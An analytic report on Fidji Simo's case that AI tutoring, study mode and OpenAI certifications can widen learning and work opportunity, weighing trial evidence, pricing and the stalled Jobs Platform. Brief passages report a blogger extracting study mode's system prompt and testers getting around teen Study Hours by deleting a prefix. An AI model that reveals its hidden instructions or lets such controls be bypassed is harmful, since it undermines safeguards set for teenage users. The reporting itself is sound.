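# Fidji Simo on AI tutoring, learning and work opportunity

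## Who Fidji Simo is and what she argues

Fidji Simo is a technology executive who ran products and business at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from August 2025 until she went on leave in April 2026. From July 2025 on, she argued that AI could give ordinary people the advantages that the well-off have long gotten from private tutors, coaches and start-up money. She wrote that a personal AI tutor for everyone would close the gap between people who have the means to learn and people who don't, and that AI tools would help people start businesses or find better work.

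ChatGPT is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in response to ordinary language. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, reports that it has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, a count OpenAI shared with reporters around the start of December 2026. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, OpenAI acknowledges that someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, so the number of people may be lower.

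### Career

Simo worked at Facebook from 2011 to July 2021, heading the Facebook app for the last two and a half years, and then ran the grocery delivery company Instacart for four years, according to Paoli (2025), in *OpenAI’s Fidji Simo says Meta’s team didn’t anticipate risks of AI products*. She was already on OpenAI's board when OpenAI (2025) announced in May 2025 that she would become CEO of Applications, reporting to chief executive Sam Altman. She started that August. Her title later became CEO of AGI Deployment. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's term for AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Nearly two-thirds of OpenAI's staff worked under her, according to Fortune's *Fidji Simo*. In July 2026 she stepped down to become a part-time adviser, citing a chronic illness, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two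 job*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had run her products since April and continued to do so. Her other duties went to the finance chief, Sarah Friar, and the strategy chief, Jason Kwon, and OpenAI has no plan to hire a successor, according to press reports cited in PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026).

### The argument of July 2025

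Simo set out her case on 21 July 2025, a few weeks before she started the job. The reasoning of Simo (2025), in *AI as the greatest source of empowerment for all*, runs roughly like this:

1. A major new technology can spread power, by which she means the power to make better decisions and steer one's own life. It can also concentrate wealth and power among people who already have money, credentials and connections. Which of the two happens depends on how people choose to build and share the technology.
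2. Much of what gives people power has been for sale at prices that few could pay. Expert knowledge and personal coaching went mostly to the well-off. Starting a company took capital, and often the ability to write code.
3. AI can supply a version of each of these at a price most people can afford.
4. So AI can give everyone more power than before, provided that it is accessible everywhere, affordable to everyone and easy to understand.

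She sorts these goods into six "keys": knowledge, health, creative expression, economic freedom, time, and support (coaching and encouragement). This report covers knowledge and economic freedom, the two that bear on learning and work.

Her most telling example is the tutor from Stanford she once hired to teach her biology and genetics. Most people can't afford a tutor like that, she writes, and with AI they won't need to hire one. She also draws on her years at Instacart. In 2012, paying someone to shop for your groceries felt like a luxury for the very rich, but by her account Instacart's customers now mirror the US population. Good design and low prices made the service routine, and she expects AI to do the same for many other services.

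The Instacart comparison supports the third step of the argument better than the fourth. Groceries arrive whether or not the customer makes any effort, but a tutor's value depends on what the pupil does with the help. Tutoring could therefore become cheap without learning becoming widespread.

Simo also goes from "everyone gains" to the stronger claim that AI will close the gap between people with and without the means to learn. For a gap to close, the people who started behind have to gain more than the people who started ahead. They plausibly could, because the well-off already have tutors and so have less to gain. But someone who can pay for a Stanford tutor can also pay for the best version of ChatGPT, and may have more free time and better schooling to help them use it. Simo says in her essay that people learn twice as much from AI tutors as from human ones, but she gives no figure for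 whether poorer learners gain more than richer ones.

In her passage on starting businesses, Simo concedes that companies will hire fewer people because existing teams will get more done, and that some jobs will disappear entirely. She also expects many new jobs, and concludes that retraining employees and teaching everyone to use the new tools will be critical if the gains are to spread. The concession weakens her argument, because most people get their economic freedom from a wage, and by her forecast some of those wages will disappear while the replacements are still to come. Simo (2025) addressed the problem six weeks later in *Expanding economic opportunity with AI*, where she announced certifications in AI skills and a Jobs Platform to match workers with employers.

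### From access to use

In July, Simo had focused on the good things being too expensive, but by January 2026 her emphasis had moved. *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* starts from the observation that AI models can do far more than most people use them for. Hundreds of millions of people already had ChatGPT, but they lacked a reason or a way to get much out of it.

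Her remedy was to improve the product. "Raw intelligence won't be enough," she wrote, and ChatGPT would have to grow from a chatbot that waits for questions into a "super-assistant" that remembers a person's goals, connects to the services they use and offers help unasked. Her only mention of learning in this plan is one word, between writing and health in a list of things people already use ChatGPT for. The essay is a version of a strategy memo to staff, and it reads like one. She opens by saying which company will lead in AI and leaves the social purpose mostly to the end.

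OpenAI also calls this gap "capability overhang". Two days after Simo's January post on advertising (discussed below), OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defined it as the gap between what AI can do and the value people, businesses and countries get from it. In the company's usage data, the typical "power user" consumes seven times as much computing power as the typical user. Computing power is a rough measure of benefit, and OpenAI doesn't say there how it identifies power users. Still, the figure raises a problem for the July argument. If people who all have ChatGPT differ that much in how they use it, giving it to everyone could leave the old inequalities in place, or add a new one between people who know how to use AI and people who don't.

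Simo said little more in public about learning or jobs. In a November 2025 interview with WIRED, she named the certifications and mental health as her first two initiatives at OpenAI, as Paoli reported. Her long February 2026 interview with the journalist Alex Heath covered advertising, competition with Google and Anthropic, and social networks of AI agents. Reletter's *Fidji Simo* lists the five latest posts on her Substack newsletter, the last from January 2026, and none is about tutoring or employment. Her July and September 2025 essays still seem to be her fullest statements on learning and jobs.

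### What free users get, and who pays for it

Her case depends on AI being "affordable to everyone", and ChatGPT has a free plan with no time limit. The table's prices and free-plan limits come from a price tracker, CostBench's *ChatGPT Free Plan 2026* (2026), published in June 2026. Its descriptions of the paid plans come from OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?* for Go, as of July 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* for Plus and Pro, as of January.

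| Plan | Price per month | Ads | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Yes | Limited messages, image generation and research reports |
| Go | $8 | Yes | Unlimited everyday text chats, higher limits on files and images, the reasoning model GPT-5.6 Luna but not the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Plus | $20 | No | More advanced models, the coding agent Codex, more memory of past conversations |
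| Pro | $100 or $200 | No | Full access to the most powerful model, the most memory, early versions of new features |

OpenAI replaces its models every few months, but in both January and July its cheapest plans did not include its strongest models. So the access step in Simo's argument holds for a capable chatbot but not for the best one. How much that matters to a learner depends on the subject. Someone revising school algebra may never notice the difference, while someone working through graduate-level genetics, as Simo did with her tutor, might. A message limit could matter more than the model, since tutoring by question and answer uses many messages.

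Simo argues that advertising can sustain free access to ChatGPT. In OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), which she signed on 16 January, she wrote that who gets access to AI this capable will decide whether it expands opportunity or reinforces existing divides. She said ads on the Free and Go plans would let more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits or without paying. She promised that advertisers would not influence answers or see conversations, and that OpenAI would not tune the product to maximize the time people spend in it. During the initial US test, OpenAI would show no ads to users it believed to be under 18, or next to topics such as health and politics. Schoolchildren who use the free plan for tutoring therefore bring in no ad money, so other users' ads or subscriptions have to pay for their access.

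The plan marked a change of course, since Altman had once called ads a "last resort". Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a last resort business model* (2026) presents that remark alongside Simo's post and Altman's figure of about $1.4 trillion in spending commitments over eight years. Commitments that large give OpenAI reasons to sell ads that are unrelated to access. OpenAI could have both motives, and users would still get the free plan at no charge.

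OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* put ad revenue at an annualized $1 billion (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) less than 200 days after ads launched. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by then, so ads brought in about a dollar per user per year, compared with $96 a year for a Go subscription. That average includes users in the many places ads hadn't yet reached, and it may well grow. But at that level, advertising contributed little to the cost of wide access. Simo told Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red*, that ads would stay a minority of OpenAI's revenue "probably forever".

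Critics doubt that OpenAI will keep ads separate from answers. *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users can't tell whether an answer quietly favours a product, because they can't inspect how OpenAI trains its models, and that advertisers will want more than a labelled box. The center finds a hint of this in Simo's own post, where she looks forward to users asking an ad questions directly. That falls short of letting advertisers influence the answers, which she explicitly ruled out, and the center's argument is about incentives rather than anything OpenAI has done. Still, the worry applies especially to teaching, because a learner is badly placed to notice a slanted answer.

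ChatGPT's record on reach is fairly good. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that weekly use has grown fastest, in relative terms, in countries that score lower on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, schooling and life expectancy. Relative growth looks large where use started near zero, so this shows that ChatGPT is reaching poorer countries, but not that they have caught up.

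### Is the gap a lack of demand?

In *How will OpenAI compete?*, written in early 2026, the technology analyst Benedict Evans suspects that talk of a "capability gap" between what models can do and what people do with them is a way to avoid admitting that ChatGPT lacks product-market fit, meaning that it doesn't clearly meet a need people have. He points out that only about 5% of users paid and that most had not made ChatGPT a daily habit. By OpenAI's own numbers, 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. He also doubts that ad money will deepen use by paying for better models, because a better model may not help people who can't think of anything to ask.

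Evans overreaches in places. He treats the 80% as people who use ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most, but someone who sends fewer than three messages a day could still use it every day, and many of those users presumably joined partway through the year. On the main point, he and Simo are closer than his tone suggests, because she also thinks that intelligence alone won't be enough and that the product has to change. They disagree about whether people have yet to discover the uses of a chatbot or whether it doesn't have many for most of them.

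If Simo is right, people should do more with ChatGPT the longer they have it. They seem to, and that is the best reply to Evans. In a sample of accounts opened from mid-October 2025 on, OpenAI found that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The result on messages is stronger, because the count of tasks is cumulative and can only go up. The data stop at the end of May 2026, so only accounts opened by about the end of November 2025 can have a full six months of data. OpenAI also leaves unclear whether people who gave up on ChatGPT count as zeros or drop out of the average. If they drop out, part of the rise just reflects who stayed.

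The share of users who pay has also moved in Simo's favour. According to DoNews, OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026, including 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users, which puts the paying share between 6% and 7%. The December figures give about 8%. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reported that ChatGPT neared a billion weekly users about seven months later than OpenAI had hoped. Still, a product that adds 300 million weekly users in ten months doesn't have a demand problem in the ordinary sense. Evans's complaint about shallow use holds up better, since use can grow by 50% from a low level and still be low.

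None of these numbers measures whether anyone learned anything or found better work. People who keep using ChatGPT or pay for it differ from people who quit or don't pay, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the tool from the differences between its users. The standard solution is a randomized trial, which assigns people to a treatment or comparison group by chance so that researchers can attribute a difference in results to the treatment.

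## AI tutoring, study mode and the evidence on learning

In her July 2025 essay, Simo claimed that an AI tutor teaches people "twice as much" as a human one, with an even larger advantage over a traditional classroom. She didn't name a source. The closest match is a randomized trial in a Harvard physics course, which is probably where the number came from. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reported that students learned "more than twice as much in less time" with an AI tutor. However, the comparison group was taught in a class, not by human tutors.

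### The Harvard trial

In *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*, Liang describes an experiment with 194 students on an introductory course. In the first week, half worked through a lesson at home with the AI tutor while the other half covered the same material in class. The next week the groups swapped and moved on to a new topic. Everyone took a short test before and after each lesson. The median score rose from 2.75 to 4.5 with the AI tutor and from 2.75 to 3.5 in class. "More than twice" comes from comparing those gains of 1.75 and 0.75 points. The median student finished the AI lesson in 49 minutes, while the class took an hour.

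The class was hard to beat because Kestin teaches by "active learning", which usually works better than a lecture. As KQED describes it, students first struggle with problems together, then the lecturer gives feedback, and explanations come afterwards. An AI tutor that beats an active class should beat a traditional one by more, which may explain the second half of Simo's sentence. The first half doesn't follow, because a lecturer with a roomful of students can't do what a private tutor does. Doubling the gain from a class is therefore little evidence about how the AI compares with tutors. When the study came out in the journal *Scientific Reports* as *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025), its abstract no longer mentioned the doubling and reported only that students learned "significantly more".

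The tutor ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, but Kestin gave it the feedback notes he had planned to use in class and told it to make students try a problem before it revealed the answer. The result therefore applies to a tutor that an expert had prepared for these lessons. It also comes from only two lessons at one very selective university, with a test straight afterwards. The AI group worked alone at their own pace, and the pace might account for some of the gain. Harvard (2024) reported that the researchers suggested using AI to introduce new material before class, which would free up class time for advanced problems and group work.

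Trials that do compare AI with human tutors find much smaller differences. Some of the best come from surgical training, where software coaches medical students on simulated operations. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a review that pooled four studies with 268 participants, found that AI coaching had an advantage of 0.20 points on a rating of technical skill, with a margin of error extending almost to zero. The students with AI coaches also reported more distracting mental effort. In a second review, *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training*, students coached by AI did better in one trial, but another trial, with 124 students, found no significant difference. These systems track hand movements and aren't chatbots, so the results are only loosely relevant to Simo's claim.

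*Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*, from Stanford's SCALE Initiative, describes a closer test, a 2025 trial of maths tutoring by text chat that Google and the tutoring company Eedi ran with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. Google's LearnLM model drafted the replies, and a human tutor approved or edited each one before the pupil saw it. Pupils who got LearnLM's help solved about 66% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for those with human tutors alone. That gain is encouraging but nowhere near double, and it came with a human checking every message.

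### The 90% figure

Simo also cites a 2024 OpenAI study in which 90% of users said ChatGPT helped them "understand complex ideas more easily". She doesn't say how many users OpenAI asked, or which ones. If they were regular users, most of the people who had found its explanations useless had already stopped using it and so weren't asked.

An answer like this can show that the explanations feel clear, which matters because pupils tend to give up on a textbook they find impenetrable. But it can't show that the explanation was right, or that the user could reproduce it the next day without ChatGPT. People easily mistake a fluent explanation for their own understanding. Something similar happened in the Turkish school trial described below, where students who had practised with a plain chatbot did worse in the exam but didn't think they had learned less.

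### How study mode works

OpenAI launched study mode eight days after Simo's essay. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) lists the mode's main parts: questions to find out what the user already knows, hints, explanations in small sections, and quizzes with feedback. A user turns it on from the tools menu and can turn it off during a conversation.

An invented example shows the difference study mode is meant to make. A pupil who tends to forget that the 3 multiplies everything in the bracket has to solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. If she types the equation into ordinary ChatGPT, she'll normally get the full working, from 3x − 12 = 2x + 5 to x = 17. She can hand in a copy without ever expanding the bracket herself, so her mistake never comes up.

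In study mode, ChatGPT should ask how she would deal with the bracket. She writes 3x − 4 and gets x = 9. Instead of correcting her, ChatGPT asks her to put 9 back into the original equation. The left side comes to 15 and the right side to 23, so her answer is wrong. ChatGPT gives her a hint about the bracket, and she finds the missing multiplication and gets 17. It then checks whether she can do it again, perhaps with 5(x − 2) = 3x + 4. All this takes maybe ten minutes, while copying the answer took ten seconds. Study mode is meant to make her do that extra work, but a pupil with three more subjects to do might switch it off for that reason.

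Study mode uses a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. On launch day, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) got ChatGPT to reveal what he believes is the real text, with the same result from several attempts. Under these instructions, the model should ask about the user's goals and level, ask one question at a time, and above all not do the user's work.

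The obvious criticism of study mode is that OpenAI hadn't built a tutor. Engadget's *ChatGPT's Study Mode will guide students to an answer stey by step* pointed out that it didn't run on a new model, and that anyone could paste similar instructions into any chatbot. OpenAI conceded that using a prompt would cause "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations", but chose one because it could be changed quickly. The company said it would train the behaviour into its main models once it had learned what works.

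Study mode doesn't have the teacher's material that Kestin's tutor had for each problem, because it has to handle any question from anyone. The lack of worked solutions matters less than it did in 2023, since current models rarely get school algebra wrong. But a teacher also knows which mistakes a class keeps making, and a general prompt can't include that knowledge.

### Study mode in ChatGPT for Teens

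In March 2026 OpenAI still described study mode as running on custom instructions. Its next big change was to when the mode turns on. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) announced a version of ChatGPT that starts automatically for users who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom OpenAI's software classifies as under 18. It includes study mode, quizzes and interactive visualizations. When a teenager seems to be trying to shortcut an assignment, a homework reminder points them to study mode. Teenagers or their parents can also set Study Hours, when study mode is on by default.

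On 7 October OpenAI added flashcards, more quizzes and a College Planner, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. The planner tracks application deadlines, financial aid, scholarships and fee waivers (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI launches college planner in ChatGPT for Teens*). It doesn't teach a school subject, but it may be the part that best fits Simo's argument, because richer families often pay a consultant for this help.

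The reminders and Study Hours are meant to address how easily students can turn study mode off, but teenagers can still avoid the tutoring. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a new "Show me the answer" option that lets them skip it. Its testers could also leave parent-set Study Hours by deleting the "@study" prefix from a message. Test accounts registered as adults never switched to the teen version, even after the tester claimed to be 13. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a nonprofit whose head of AI programs had praised study mode in OpenAI's launch post a year earlier.

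The institute rated the whole product an "unacceptable risk", mainly because of how it handled teenagers in crisis. OpenAI disputes the findings and says the tests didn't reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). The ways around study mode are separate from the crisis tests. An answer button is a defensible design, since a pupil who is stuck sometimes needs to see the solution, but it means study mode still depends on the pupil wanting to learn.

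### Practice with AI, exams without it

In a trial at a Turkish high school, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned classes, nearly a thousand students in all, to practise maths in one of three ways (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). One group used their books and notes. Another used a plain chatbot running on GPT-4. The third used the same model with guardrails, which had the solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes and was instructed to give hints instead of answers. All the students then took an exam without AI.

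During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the group with books, and students with the guarded one scored 127% higher. In the exam, the plain-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group with books. The guarded-chatbot group did about as well as the group with books.

The guardrails prevented the harm, but the large gain in practice did not show up in the exam. Anyone who had looked only at the practice scores would have concluded that both chatbots were excellent teachers. The distinction between practice scores and exam results may be the most important one in the debate, and it counts against both Simo's "twice as much" claim and the view that all AI help is harmful.

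Aigazine reports on a smaller trial with a longer follow-up, in which researchers split 120 undergraduates into a group that studied with ChatGPT and a group that used traditional methods, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group scored 11 percentage points lower. The report doesn't give the model version. The students used ChatGPT as an ordinary study aid, so the result is consistent with the Turkish result for the plain chatbot. The trial didn't test guided tutoring over that period.

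OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes the company's trial of study mode with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Two groups each got a version of study mode, and the control group used Google Search and YouTube with AI summaries turned off. Sessions nominally lasted 40 minutes. OpenAI counted everyone offered study mode, however much they used it, which is the right way to judge a tool that people are free to ignore.

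In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group in relative terms, which would mean an average of 69 points if the control group averaged 60. In neuroscience, OpenAI couldn't distinguish the study mode students' results from the control group's, and it says technical problems cut into their study time. OpenAI doesn't name the model, and it was still analysing the data in March 2026. Students took the exams after the study sessions, so the scores are closer to a measure of learning than practice scores are, but they don't show how long the learning lasted.

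The trial also had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so it can show that study mode beats searching the web, at least in one subject, but not that the questions and hints made the difference. OpenAI says the early results give it confidence in "a pedagogically aligned AI interaction style", but supporting that claim would require a comparison with an ordinary chatbot, like the one Bastani and colleagues made.

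The largest of OpenAI's published experiments measured how well students did a writing task, not how much they learned. In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) gave some of 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Milan access to ChatGPT with GPT-4o, some a short training in causal reasoning, some both and some neither. The students then had 45 minutes to write up to 180 words of advice on how the university shop could attract more alumni. ChatGPT raised scores by 0.86 points, from about 2.1 on a five-point scale. The reasoning training didn't raise scores, but it led students to offer more varied ideas and say more about why an idea might work or fail.

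Students had ChatGPT open while they wrote and were not tested without it afterward, so the result is about work done with AI. The researchers also randomized by class, assigning 13 classes to four conditions, which makes the experiment much smaller than the total of 1,053 students suggests. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes the result under the heading "AI helped students close an expertise gap". It later acknowledges that when AI can help students produce polished work, the final answer "tells us less about what a student actually understands". That is correct, and it applies to the heading too, because the study didn't test what expertise the students had without ChatGPT.

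### Do weaker and poorer learners gain more?

Simo expects AI tutors to close the gap between learners. To do this, they would need to be better than what a pupil has when their parents can't afford a tutor, which is a search engine, some videos and perhaps an older sibling. They wouldn't need to be better than human tutors. The microeconomics result therefore supports her view better than the Harvard trial does, even though the measured effect is smaller.

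Her argument also depends on poorer learners gaining more than richer ones, and none of the results above compares the two. Harvard and Bocconi are selective universities, and their students are already past the stage of education where most people fall behind. OpenAI's *Ensuring AI use in education leads to opportunity* (2026) names college-age adults as ChatGPT's biggest adopters, and OpenAI built study mode with college students in mind. These groups aren't the obvious candidates for catching up either. The Youth AI Safety Institute puts the share of 9- to 17-year-olds who have tried a chatbot at 67%, but that figure doesn't show how many use one for regular guided study.

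The evidence that AI helps weaker performers most comes from work done with AI. Asirvatham and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT made professionals faster and better at writing tasks, with the biggest gains among the less able. Suppose two pupils would score 40 and 80 on an essay without ChatGPT, but both score 85 with it. If they score 40 and 80 again when they write the next essay without it, the gap in their own writing ability has not narrowed.

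Whether AI narrows that second gap depends a lot on who chooses guided help over answers. The Turkish trial suggests that this choice matters more than access, since the same model did harm in one form and none in the other. Pupils who are behind have the most to gain from being taught, but they also have the strongest reasons to take the answer, because the work is harder for them and takes longer. Parents can use Study Hours to encourage guided help, if they know the setting exists and have time to link the accounts and monitor them. The children of those parents are more likely to be getting help already. None of the trials tested this directly, and the effect could be different, since a shy pupil who never dares to ask a teacher might well ask a chatbot.

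A study in Estonia could provide more evidence. OpenAI, the University of Tartu and Stanford are following nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months, a far broader group than the undergraduates in most of these experiments. They plan to track persistence, motivation and memory as well as test scores, using measures that OpenAI helped to develop. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* expresses suspicion of a company that invents a new measure to show that its product works. The suspicion is reasonable, though the measures include outside tests and can incorporate schools' own exam scores. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) noted in March that OpenAI had published no long-term results. The most useful results for testing Simo's claim would be scores on exams taken without AI, reported separately for students from richer and poorer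 homes.

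## Career change, certifications and the Jobs Platform

Simo gave the fullest answer to people worried about their jobs on 4 September 2025, in the post announcing OpenAI's certifications and Jobs Platform. Simo wrote that AI would be disruptive and that OpenAI "can't eliminate that disruption", but said OpenAI could make more people fluent in AI, meaning able to use AI tools well at work, and connect them with companies that need those skills.

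Under Simo's plan, workers learn to use AI through the OpenAI Academy, the company's free training programme, and use ChatGPT's study mode to prepare for a test. They take the test in ChatGPT and earn a certificate at one of several levels, from the basics up to prompt engineering (writing effective instructions for an AI model). The certificate is meant to show employers that someone is good with AI, which is hard to tell from a CV. The Jobs Platform then uses AI to match workers with employers. Each step depends on the next, because a certificate does little for a job seeker if no employer asks for it.

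Simo named partners for each stage, including the employers Walmart and John Deere, the consultancies Boston Consulting Group and Accenture, and the job site Indeed. The Jobs Platform would have a track for local businesses and local governments, which struggle to compete with large companies for staff. The Texas Association of Business, for example, wanted to use it to connect thousands of Texas employers with people who could modernize their firms. OpenAI committed to certifying 10 million Americans by 2030. Simo gave no launch date for the platform, but Fortune (2025) reported that a spokesperson had told TechCrunch it could be ready by mid-2026.

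A month later, OpenAI stated the goal more loosely. *AI at Work* (2025), its set of policy proposals from October, said the certifications would help 10 million Americans "improve their AI skills", which people can do without becoming certified. The company went back to "certify" in December. *AI at Work* also promised to link both programmes to OpenAI's data centre sites, starting in Abilene, Texas, in 2026.

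### From the first courses to the King's Trust

The first two courses appeared on 9 December 2025. AI Foundations ran inside ChatGPT, where learners could practise work tasks and get feedback. OpenAI (2025) started it as a pilot with Walmart, Lowe's, Accenture, the Delaware governor's office and several others, and planned to widen access after learning from them for a couple of months. Staff and students at Arizona State University and California State University joined separate pilots. The other course, for schoolteachers, opened to the public on the learning site Coursera the same day.

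On 14 January 2026 Chaya Nayak, OpenAI's head of certifications and the Jobs Platform, described the programme to a committee of the US House of Representatives. She repeated the 10 million goal and explained how OpenAI would use hiring results to revise the courses (*Testimony of Chaya Nayak*, 2026). If employers kept rejecting people with a certain certificate, OpenAI could find out and change what it taught. This is a sensible design, and better than most training providers manage, but it depends on having a platform that records who gets hired.

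In June, OpenAI (2026) added three more courses to the Academy, this time pitched to organizations that wanted their existing staff to use AI more. Learners who finished got a certificate of completion, which companies could use to "recognize participation" and "celebrate early adopters". In *OpenAI Academy Adds Four Role-Based Learning Paths*, Blake (2026) reports that on 21 September the Academy added learning paths for developers, business leaders, educators and general office workers, along with badges for passing a test.

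The Academy also began training others to teach. *OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program* (2026) describes a pilot in which schools, workforce organizations and small-business networks nominate staff, who learn the curriculum and pass an assessment before running their own workshops. OpenAI said the most valuable part of its training was giving people time to try the tools on their own work with a mentor on hand.

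The project aimed most directly at people without work is in Britain. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a £1 million donation to the King's Trust, a youth charity, to help up to 25,000 young people build AI skills over 18 months. Those who are not in education, employment or training get priority. The donation comes to £40 each if all 25,000 take part, so most will get only brief training unless the charity adds a good deal of its own money. The Trust also plans to launch nationally recognized AI qualifications. None of this counts towards the target of 10 million, which is for Americans.

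### What a badge or certificate takes

By September 2026 OpenAI had four kinds of credential, and their names are easy to mix up.

| Credential | What the learner has to do | Does OpenAI call it a certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Academy badge | Finish one course and score at least 80% on its test | No |
| Pathway certificate of completion | Finish every course in a pathway and score at least 80% on each test | No |
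| AI Foundations certification | Finish the version of the course inside ChatGPT, including its final assessment | Yes, for that course |
| Full OpenAI Certification | Take further courses and complete a hands-on project | Yes |

The badge is quick to earn. According to OpenAI's help page for Academy courses, the Academy's own AI Foundations course, which shares its name with the one in ChatGPT, takes 60 to 75 minutes. The three courses in the Foundations pathway take about four hours together. Each test has 10 to 20 questions drawn at random from a bank of 50, and anyone who fails can try again with a new draw. A learner who knows the answers to 30 of the 50 questions and gets the rest wrong would pass a ten-question test about one time in seven. If she took it up to five times and learned nothing in between, she would have a slightly better than even chance of getting the badge.

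That may be fine for a free introductory course, but Blake presents the badge as a standardized credential that lets employers gauge how good their workers are with AI. OpenAI claims less for it, stating that badges and completion certificates "are not certifications" and don't guarantee that the holder can get a certification later.

Simo's plan relies on the certifications, which are much harder to access. She had written that "anyone" would be able to prepare in study mode and become certified inside ChatGPT. A year later, the certification app, OpenAI Certified, was open only to business and university customers, and only by invitation, according to its OpenAI help page. A Walmart employee might get access through work, but someone who has just lost a job at a small firm can't, even though the Jobs Platform was meant to help people in that position. The exception is the teachers' course,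 which anyone can take on Coursera and which ends in its own certificate.

### Where the Jobs Platform stands

It is unclear whether the Jobs Platform still exists as a project. OpenAI called it "upcoming" in December 2025, and Nayak told Congress on 14 January 2026 that the company planned to launch it "soon". That testimony seems to be the last official mention of it. The spokesperson's date of mid-2026 has passed, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a launch, a delay or a cancellation.

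OpenAI most likely set the Jobs Platform aside for other work. In March 2026 Simo told employees that the company was pausing all "side quests" to concentrate on coding and other high-productivity uses, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). The following week OpenAI announced that it would shut down its video app Sora. Built In's *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'* lists the Jobs Platform among these projects, along with Sora and ChatGPT Health. Built In's list doesn't prove that OpenAI dropped the platform, but Simo had announced it herself before telling staff about the pause, and she went on leave a month later.

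OpenAI's later publications follow the same pattern. The section on workers in OpenAI's (2026) public policy agenda, published in June, covered training, regional AI hubs and partnerships with unions, but not the Jobs Platform or certifications. In November, the Academy's catalogue, where OpenAI invites visitors to "Build the AI skills your organization needs", did not mention certification or finding a job. OpenAI has continued to offer training for companies' existing staff but has said little about its plan to help people find new jobs.

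### Ten million by 2030

The certification goal was ambitious from the start. If "by 2030" means by the end of that year, OpenAI had 64 months from Simo's announcement and needed to issue about 156,000 certificates a month. If it means before 2030 begins, OpenAI needed to issue about 192,000 a month.

It is unclear how many certificates OpenAI has issued. *OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program* reports more than 250 events and more than 4 million people "engaging" with the Academy's content. The 4 million could include people who watched only one video, so these figures don't show how many earned certificates. The Coursera page for OpenAI's *ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers* gives a firmer number, listing 30,750 learners by May 2026. Even if all of them were American and passed, that would be 0.3% of the goal after about five months. The pilots with employers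 will have added more, possibly many more, since Walmart alone could put a huge number of people through a course.

Every slow month raises the number of certifications needed in each remaining month. If OpenAI were starting from zero in December 2026, it would need about 204,000 certifications a month to reach its target by the end of 2030, or 270,000 a month to reach it before 2030 begins. It could meet the target by opening the app to everyone and counting a short course as a certification, but that would make the certificate worth less to the people who hold it.

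### Do AI skills raise pay?

OpenAI's main argument for getting certified is higher pay. In December 2025 it wrote that workers with AI skills earn "about 50% more" than those without. Nayak told Congress "up to 50 percent", which presents an average as a maximum. Both claims rely on the accounting and consulting firm PwC, whose 2025 Global AI Jobs Barometer put the wage premium at 56%.

PwC worked from close to a billion job ads. Roughly speaking, it compared pay in ads that asked for AI skills with pay in those for the same occupation that didn't. Comparing within occupations is a strength, because otherwise the result would mostly show that software engineers earn more than cooks.

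But two ads for the same occupation can differ in many other ways. In an invented example, one ad for a marketing analyst offers $60,000 and another, which asks for AI skills, offers $93,600, or 56% more. The second employer may also be a richer company in a more expensive city, and it may want someone who can build statistical models and has six years of experience. An analyst in the first job wouldn't gain any of those advantages by spending an afternoon on AI Foundations. The certificate might get her a raise, or an interview she wouldn't have had, but the premium doesn't measure how much the certificate adds to her pay. Measuring that would take a randomized trial of the course that tracked workers' pay for a year or two.

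The size of the premium is a reason for caution, because PwC's estimate a year earlier was 25%. The value of knowing how to use AI is unlikely to have more than doubled in twelve months. The average could rise that fast if different employers started asking for AI skills, or if employers started asking for them in different jobs.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study of freelancers written with the marketplace Upwork and published in November 2026, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets but also involve more hours, so larger budgets don't necessarily mean higher hourly pay. For example, a $1,500 project that takes 30 hours and a $1,000 project that takes 20 both pay $50 an hour. Larger budgets may still help a freelancer who is short of work.

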